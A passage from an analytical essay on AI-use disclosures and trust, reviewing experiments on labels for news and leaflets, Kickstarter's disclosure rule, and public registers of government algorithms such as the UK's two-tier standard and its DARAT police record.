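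Outside an experiment, the system would first have to estimate how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of doing this from earlier answers and results. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The estimates also depended on knowing whether each earlier answer had been right, and a chatbot that advises a parent on a dose seldom finds this out.

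## Notices that AI was used

Chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI system, but people who read a news article or a hospital leaflet may not know that AI helped to write it unless the publisher tells them. Experiments on disclosures of AI use, such as "This article was created using AI", are only partly relevant to whether tiered disclosures calibrate trust, because they mostly measure trust in the person or organisation that used the AI. A disclosure of AI use also gives readers little idea of where the work may be wrong, unlike a limitation disclosure.

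A fall in trust after a notice that AI was used is calibrated only if the work is less reliable than readers would otherwise assume. Suppose a hospital labels two leaflets for parents as AI-written. A pharmacist has checked every dose in one, and nobody has checked the other. If the label lowers parents' trust in both equally, it protects readers of the unchecked leaflet but discourages readers of the checked one from following good advice.

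*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altay and Gilardi found a similar pattern with news headlines. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. It lowered trust without any sign that it helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

### One line or a paragraph

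Prajod and colleagues tested whether the level of detail in a notice affects readers' trust. They used ChatGPT to produce short political and lifestyle articles, some by lightly editing a published story and others by largely rewriting one. Each participant read four articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no notices. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice on each article, and another saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

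The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute but analysed only 34. The other six had missed the notice or not read it in at least one session, although the instructions told them to read it.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
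| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

Detailed notices significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Subscriptions also fell overall, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The fall was significant for largely AI-written articles, where only 4 of the 18 people who saw detailed notices would subscribe.

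The session without notices always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the differences between sessions with and without notices. The comparison between one-line and detailed notices avoids this problem, but the groups had only 16 and 18 people. The detailed notices also disclosed more AI use. On lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the detailed notice mentioned suggestions on structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional AI use rather than to the level of detail.

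Readers could see the headline and logo of the original story by using a token, and they believed tokens were in short supply. They checked sources more often when there was a notice. In interviews, 22 of the 34 readers said they had checked because the topic interested them, 19 mentioned trust, and only 4 mentioned the AI, so the extra checking may not show useful caution.

Participants in the experiment could not request a fuller notice, but 15 suggested a short one with more detail behind a link or icon. Most people (22) preferred the detailed notice to the one-line notice. Of the 11 who preferred one line, 8 wanted a way to get more detail. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a separate study with 32 readers, found that text notices were the worst way to convey how journalists and AI had shared the work, while a chatbot gave readers the most in-depth information.

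### Why people trust AI users less

Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025, *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*). In every experiment, disclosing AI use reduced participants' trust in the person or firm. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell by 16 per cent for a professor who used AI for grading, 18 per cent for firms that used it in advertisements and 20 per cent for graphic designers. Trust still fell when people disclosed that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only proofread the work. It also fell among participants who often used AI.

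Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, where legitimacy is the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they divide this reaction into steps. People first notice that using AI is not typical of the job. They then doubt that the person is committed to the work, and that the result is authentic and reflects the person's own judgement. These doubts lower their trust.

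To test this account, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a dismissal letter. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter trusted the director 0.46 standard deviations less and found him less typical, committed and authentic. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the disclosure caused these reactions. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that it does not show that one reaction led to the next.

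None of the three concerns is directly about errors. A director who has ChatGPT write a dismissal letter may deserve less trust as an employer even if the letter is flawless. For a leaflet on medicines, doubts about the author's commitment could be reasonable, since a less committed author may check less carefully. But whether the leaflet expresses the author's own judgement has little to do with whether the dose is right. If the account is correct, the penalty should also shrink as AI use becomes normal, even if AI makes as many mistakes as before.

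*Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) tested how 683 people responded to disclosures that AI had been used for different journalistic tasks. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at random to estimate the effect of each. Disclosing AI use made news seem less trustworthy for every task, but the size of the effect varied by task and with readers' political position and knowledge of AI in journalism. This design can show that naming a task reduces trust, but not whether AI does that task badly enough to justify the reduction.

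### What backers paid on Kickstarter

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by reporting less trust. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, misplaced trust can cost people money because the projects they fund may never be finished. Since 29 August 2023, the site has required creators to state on the project's page whether and how they used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, using keywords to identify those related to AI. After the rule took effect, AI-related projects raised 39.8 per cent less money from 23.9 per cent fewer backers, relative to the change for other projects.

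This comparison shows the effect of the rule only if the two kinds of project would otherwise have changed in parallel. They did so in the year before the rule, which supports the assumption, but growing hostility to AI or a wave of poor AI projects at about the same time as the rule could have produced the same result. The 39.8 per cent is also not the effect of showing backers a notice, because most of the AI-related projects probably carried none. The keywords picked out about 15 per cent of all projects, while only 6 per cent of projects after the rule disclosed AI use.

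Wang and Liang also used a language model and other software to classify the wording of the disclosures. The table converts their estimates into approximate differences in the money raised.

| Feature of the disclosure | Money raised, compared with disclosures without the feature |
|---|---|
| Explicit about how the creator used AI | About twice as much |
| Personal and candid | About twice as much |
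| Showed that AI produced most of the output | About 55% less |
| Very positive in tone | About 40% less |

Creators chose their own wording, so those who wrote clear disclosures may also have had better projects. Four small online experiments, with 266 people in the analysis, deal with this problem by assigning the wording at random. In one of them, people rated their willingness to pledge at 4.8 out of 7 after an explicit disclosure and 3.2 after a vague one. They also thought the creator was more competent after the explicit one. This is good evidence that clear wording does better than vague wording, although nobody had to pledge real money. It does not show that a clear disclosure does better than no disclosure, because every participant saw one.

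Wang and Liang did not examine whether projects delivered what they promised. Backers were right to give less to AI-heavy projects if those projects failed more often, but otherwise the disclosures cost good projects money.

### Trials in newsrooms

Trusting News, an organisation that helps journalists earn public trust, worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that put AI notices on real stories. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42 per cent of readers who answered a linked survey said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 per cent said it made them more likely to. Lynn Walsh of Trusting News told WVXU (2026) that strong, mostly negative feelings about AI were "overshadowing" attempts to reassure people.

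The survey cannot show how much the notices changed trust. Readers chose whether to answer, so people with strong views on AI were probably overrepresented, and no comparison group read the same stories without a notice. Trusting News therefore also ran two randomised experiments with online panels.

In the first, 3,995 people read a story from an invented news organisation. Some saw no label or a label saying that the journalists had used no AI. Others saw a label saying only that the journalists had used AI, or a longer one that explained how, mentioned human review or also gave the reason. Confidence in the organisation was highest with no label or the "no AI" label. Among the AI labels, confidence rose with the amount of detail, mainly for people who already trusted the news.

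The Trusting News result conflicts with Prajod and colleagues' finding that detailed notices lowered trust. On whether detail helps, the Trusting News experiment deserves more weight because it was far larger and each version of its notice built on the previous one. Neither experiment varied the accuracy of the articles, so neither shows how much trust was warranted.

In the second experiment, 2,008 people saw real stories from Swiss Info and *USA Today*, with the same detailed notice in different places. Disclosing AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and the small fall in trust for AI summaries could be due to chance. More than 80 per cent of people noticed the disclosure when it was in a sidebar or at the bottom of the page. When they had to move the cursor over a label to see it, 44 per cent noticed it on average, and only 26 per cent did on the translated story.

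### The incentive to stay vague

If honest detail reduces trust, a publisher has a reason to keep the short layer vague and put the detail where few people will see it. Some of the researchers' practical advice leans toward this approach. Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour concise notices, and Trusting News suggests that a notice readers have to click on may be "a happy medium" because it avoids "attracting unwanted attention". Such a notice lets the publisher meet the demand for disclosure and avoid most of the reaction, but it leaves most readers uninformed.

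The incentive to be vague is probably strongest for those who used AI the most. On Kickstarter, projects with explicit notices raised more money, but those whose notices revealed heavy AI use raised much less. A creator who used AI only to tidy up some text gains by explaining this clearly, while one who used it for nearly everything may prefer to write that AI "supported the creative process". Readers who see only vague notices then cannot tell light use from heavy use.

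A more detailed notice can also raise trust without telling readers anything about reliability. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) tested AI-generated news images on 1,171 people. The images lowered trust compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure. But people reacted better if the newsroom explained that it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than if it cited costs or gave a simple disclaimer. Protecting victims is a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't make the picture more accurate. A list of sources is more useful because readers can check it. Prajod and colleagues describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which such a list reduced the loss of trust in articles labelled as AI-generated.

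Disclosure does not always carry a penalty. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites research on advertising by Koning and Voorveld in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. Wang and Liang cite a study of short-video platforms in which disclosure could make users more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. An organisation whose audience already likes AI may therefore have the opposite incentive, to advertise its use of AI more than the quality of the work justifies.

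### When concealment comes to light

Organisations that say nothing about AI also take a risk. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some people saw a label on each post stating that AI had generated or edited it. Others learned only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and decided not to disclose it. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those who had seen the labels. Ober likewise reports that, in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use.

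Early disclosure also had drawbacks. It lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points, although they were real CDC posts that, as far as the researchers knew, no AI had written, so the fall had nothing to do with their quality. People who saw the labels also learned slightly less. Long and colleagues describe this as 17 per cent less knowledge, but 17 per cent is the fall in the odds of answering a question correctly, which is about three percentage points at the average score of 79 per cent. They also report a fall in trust in the CDC itself in their results, but deny any such effect in their discussion.

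The risk of exposure makes it worthwhile to disclose AI use only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a label disclosing AI use lowers trust in a hospital by 2 points, and exposure after silence lowers it by 8. Silence then loses more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above one in four (2 ÷ 8). An organisation that expects nobody to look may therefore stay silent, even though exposure would badly damage trust in it.

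A vague notice is safer for the hospital than no notice. If the hospital labels its leaflet "produced with the help of AI" and a journalist later finds that AI wrote all of it and nobody checked the doses, the hospital can reply that it disclosed the AI from the start. None of these experiments tested how much trust people lose when they learn that a notice was true but left out important information.

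## Public two-tier records in use

Companies and newsrooms can usually choose how vague their notices are, but a government can limit its departments' freedom to do so by making them all fill in the same form. The United Kingdom has done this with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public records of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Only 18 per cent of countries require the disclosure of government AI systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

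Each record has two tiers. In the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), Tier 1 is a one-sheet summary in simple language for the general public. Tier 2 takes up eight more sheets and is mainly for journalists, researchers, civil society groups and other public bodies, though anyone can read it. The organisation that uses the tool completes both tiers, and the government publishes them on its website. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, point out that no outside body checks the records and that an organisation faces no formal penalty for failing to publish one.

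### A police record, tier by tier

In 2022 the register added a record for DARAT, a tool that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces planned to use in domestic abuse cases to help officers grade the risk of further harm. According to Pi and colleagues, the record's two tiers cover the tool's purpose, scope, and data sources, as well as 46 risk factors.

When a person reports abuse, the officer decides whether to rely on the tool, whereas a parent using a chatbot makes that decision themselves. The person who reported the abuse can only accept the officer's decision or challenge it. For her, the equivalent of appropriate reliance is to challenge a wrong grade and accept a correct one.

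Suppose an officer grades her risk as low. She could learn from a plain summary of the tool that an algorithm may have influenced the grade, and ask whether it had. But she would first have to know that the record exists, because it is on a government website and does not come with the officer's decision.

The detailed tier would be more useful to her, or more likely to her lawyer or a support worker. They could compare the 46 factors with what the police had recorded about her and point out mistakes. But in Lee and See's terms, a list of factors is information about process. It doesn't show how often the tool's grades are wrong, or for which people, so she could correct a mistake in the data and still not know how far to trust the grade.

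An assessment of the tool's impact might have helped with this. According to the record, one would be provided before the police began using DARAT, but Pi and colleagues found that nobody had added it by 2025. The record also didn't show that the police had put DARAT on hold, which was known only from other sources. Organisations are supposed to update a record after any substantive change, but they decide what counts as substantive and have no fixed deadline.

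### What the public asked for in 2021

The two tiers came partly from BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a research company's study for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The company recruited 36 people, and 32 completed the four-week study in April and May 2021. They did online tasks and joined video discussions about imagined uses of algorithms to choose job applicants to interview, decide where to send police officers, and check for unpaid parking. In the last phase they designed their own notices. The group was varied but not representative, so its figures are only a rough guide to public opinion.

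Hardly any participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. Once they learned this, they wanted all the information to be available somewhere but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. One said, "you don't read everything but it's important to be there". They also expected journalists and researchers to go through the details for them.

The table shows how participants ranked nine kinds of information (nine points for first place, one for last) and which tier they later assigned each kind to. Tier two also included everything in tier one.

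| Kind of information | Average points | Participants' tier |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | 7.21 | One |
| Why the organisation uses it | 7.18 | One |
| Risks | 5.82 | Two |
| Who is affected | 5.70 | Two |
| Data | 5.12 | Two |
| Whom to contact | 4.42 | One |
| Human oversight | 3.88 | Two |
| Technical details, including accuracy and failure rates | 3.52 | Two |
| Commercial partners | 2.15 | Two |

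The category that included accuracy and failure rates, which people most need to calibrate their trust, ranked eighth. Its label, "technicalities", may partly explain the low ranking, since participants had asked for evidence from pilot studies that an algorithm worked before they saw the categories.

Risks came third in the ranking, but participants still left them out of tier one, partly because some thought mentioning risks would cause needless alarm. "I'd rather not know risks and just go with it," one said. People reading only this short tier would therefore have learned what an algorithm was for and whom to ask about it, but not where it tends to fail.

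Participants' average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the parking system, 4.7 for the policing system and 3.9 for the recruitment system. Their trust depended on how likely and how serious they thought a bad outcome would be. As participants learned more during the study, one man's trust in the policing system rose from 4 to 7, while one woman's fell from 7 to 5. The policing system was imaginary, so neither change can count as better or worse calibration.

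BritainThinks concluded that publishing information on a website would have little effect on public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. It expected signs, letters and local announcements to have more effect. The study did not test this by sending anyone a notice, so the conclusion rests on what participants said in discussion. The conclusion is plausible because people in the Trusting News experiment were much more likely to notice a disclosure in plain view than one hidden behind a label.

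The government adopted two tiers but defined them differently from the participants. In the participants' design, tier one reached people who weren't looking for it, such as through a sign at the entrance to a car park or a line in a job advertisement, and tier two was the full information on a website. In the government's template, Tier 1 is a summary that goes on the website with the rest of the record, so both of its tiers fall within the participants' tier two. The template has no counterpart to the car park sign, the part of the design that BritainThinks expected to do the most good, so a driver who never visits the website sees neither tier.

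### From six records to more than 130

While the standard was voluntary, few organisations used it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 and introduced the requirement in phases. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the register gained 53 records in a year and had 59 by May 2025, which implies it had six a year earlier. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, later put the total at 125. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) counted 133 in mid-2026. Tesseract's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives the highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies.

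According to the Government Digital Service, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. This shows that the mandate worked, at least for those tools. Each organisation identifies its own tools for the register, which covers those that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly.

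Another catalogue of government technology, Public Sector Tech Watch, lists 135 AI systems in the UK, but Das and Guha could match only six of them to records on the official register. The two lists have different rules about what to include, and Das and Guha may have overlooked matches where the names differed, so the other 129 are not necessarily gaps in the register. Still, failing to find a tool on the register does not show that the government doesn't use it.

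The Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that reviews governments' promises to be more open, recorded "No Notable Results" for a British commitment in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. The commitment, for 2021 to 2023, was mainly about helping citizens challenge decisions made with algorithms. Officials considered putting appeal routes into a new data protection bill, but decided against it while the algorithmic transparency standard was still a pilot. The verdict therefore shows that people had gained no new way to appeal by 2023, but it does not assess whether the records published since then inform anyone. In a later and more favourable account of the standard, the Open Government Partnership acknowledges that the public may not actively look for the information.

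### An evaluation without published findings

The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of the records, dated March 2026, among its completed work. It says it "analysed published records" to find out how well they increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It also says the work provided insights for future policy, but doesn't describe them. Searches turned up no published report of the evaluation.

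The method, as described, could not have answered the question by itself. Analysing records can show whether they are complete and easy to read, but finding out what people learn from them requires a study of readers.

A record that lowered trust in a bad tool by describing it honestly would also have failed the Government Digital Service's criterion. A better evaluation would show people a mix of right and wrong decisions made with a tool, and give half of those people the record. If the record worked, the people who had it would challenge more of the wrong decisions than the others did, but no more of the right ones.

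### Developers' cards

AI developers have more freedom over what to include in their model cards and system cards than British departments have with their public records. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from five leading developers and found large differences in scope and emphasis. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, including tests by outside organisations. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised matters such as its environmental footprint and fine-tuning, while xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on when the model refuses requests and how well it withstands attacks. A reader comparing the models' safety for a particular purpose might find the relevant test in one document and nothing comparable in another.

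The same paper checked 100 model cards for a list of topics. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most important for safety. These figures show only whether a card mentions a topic, so they may overstate how much a reader can learn. They also suggest that the full layer can omit the same information as the short one, in which case a careful user would not find it by opening the full document.

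A card for a general-purpose model also cannot describe every product that uses it. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot built it on another company's language model. The model's card might report good results on medical examinations, but the chatbot's errors on children's doses could depend on its own instructions and the drug information it draws on. The chatbot company would have to test those doses itself and write its own warning, because a link to the model's card would add a layer of disclosure without telling the parent about the errors.

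No known study has measured who reads system cards or what readers conclude from them. Counting page visits would be a start, but it would not distinguish a journalist who studied the results from a visitor who left after the first paragraph.

### The layers in EU law

The EU's AI Act assigns different information to different readers. People who deal directly with an AI system must be able to tell that it is AI. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use these systems in their work ("deployers") must receive instructions covering the systems' accuracy and known limits. Authorities will be able to demand the technical documentation.

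Suppose a hospital offers the medical chatbot to parents, and the law classes the chatbot as high-risk. The parent learns only that the chatbot is an AI system. If the developer has found the problem with children's doses, the instructions to the hospital should describe it. The hospital can then warn parents or block questions about children's doses. Blocking them would protect even a parent who ignores every notice. But the parent's safety depends on the hospital reading the instructions, since the parent doesn't get the warning directly.

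The Act also requires a public database of high-risk systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. An EU police force with a tool like DARAT would probably register it there. People would then have less access to records of the systems that could affect them most seriously, and would have to depend on the authorities to read those records.

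Specialists can also find gaps between the layers. Peljto and colleagues examined the Dutch national standard for algorithm records and one developed by a network of European cities. Neither has a field for attaching or linking to a developer's model card. A researcher who finds a language model in a Dutch record may therefore have to search elsewhere for evidence of how well it works.

### Whether specialists use the detailed tier

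If ordinary people seldom read the records, the case for the detailed tier depends on specialist readers, as in Hintze's defence of long privacy statements. Pi and colleagues cite *Automated Racism*, a 2025 report by Amnesty International UK, as an example of a civil society group using the UK register's data to investigate government algorithms. This supports part of the argument, since a campaign group examined data on the public's behalf that most people were unlikely to examine themselves. But Pi and colleagues do not report that a record led the police to correct or withdraw a tool.

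Interviews in the Netherlands are less encouraging. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from public organisations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. The authorities and watchdogs, who are the intended specialist readers, did not find the registers useful, and public organisations disclosed information selectively. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of the study, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

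Nieuwenhuizen found a possible benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading the records. Filling one in makes officials consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they are managing its risks. She calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations". Hintze makes a similar claim about companies that write long privacy statements. Nieuwenhuizen's evidence comes from interviews and policy documents, so it shows that this effect is plausible but doesn't show how often it leads an organisation to fix or abandon a system.

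*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some automatically, while officers make all refusals. The department published an impact assessment and a technical review by the National Research Council. The reviewers praised the system's simple decision tree but recommended trying more complex models, and the department replied that it had kept the simpler method because it was easier to explain. The reviewers got a reasoned answer, which outside readers of a published record are not guaranteed. The review was also a required check that the department had arranged, so it is not evidence that publication attracts critical readers.

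The review also didn't contain the information applicants wanted. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and studied the roughly 5 per cent that were about visitor visas. Applicants compared bank balances, family ties and waiting times to work out why officers had refused some people and not others. One asked why C$1,500 was not enough for a friend's four-hour stopover. The study did not establish whether these applicants had read the impact assessment. The assessment contained little about which features of an application the system used, and only 9 of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer.

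The visa officers receive no information about the system's rules or its analysis of an application. According to the impact assessment, this keeps the system from directly influencing their judgement. The department tries to prevent overreliance by giving officers less information, which is the opposite of a tiered disclosure. Das and colleagues did not test whether this approach works.

In China, the detailed disclosures go to a reader with much more power, the internet regulator. Companies that offer AI services to the public must file technical information and a security self-assessment with it, while the public sees only basic facts such as a service's name and purpose. By November 2025 the register had 5,822 entries. A company that doesn't complete the process can be unable to launch its service, and Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have removed apps that did not comply.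 These removals enforce the duty to register, so they don't show that officials found dangerous faults in the filings. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed filings. The filings serve the state's aims, including control over services that can influence public opinion, as well as users' safety.

In 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended a milder version of enforcement for the UK, concluding that a register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries. A routine review could have caught the missing impact assessment in the DARAT record. Without routine reviews, a problem comes to light only if a volunteer happens to look. If campaigners and journalists together investigated five of the 136 records each year (an invented figure, but not an obviously low one), they would need about 27 years to cover the register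 once. They would sensibly start with the tools that looked most dangerous, but they would have to identify them from what the organisations had chosen to write.
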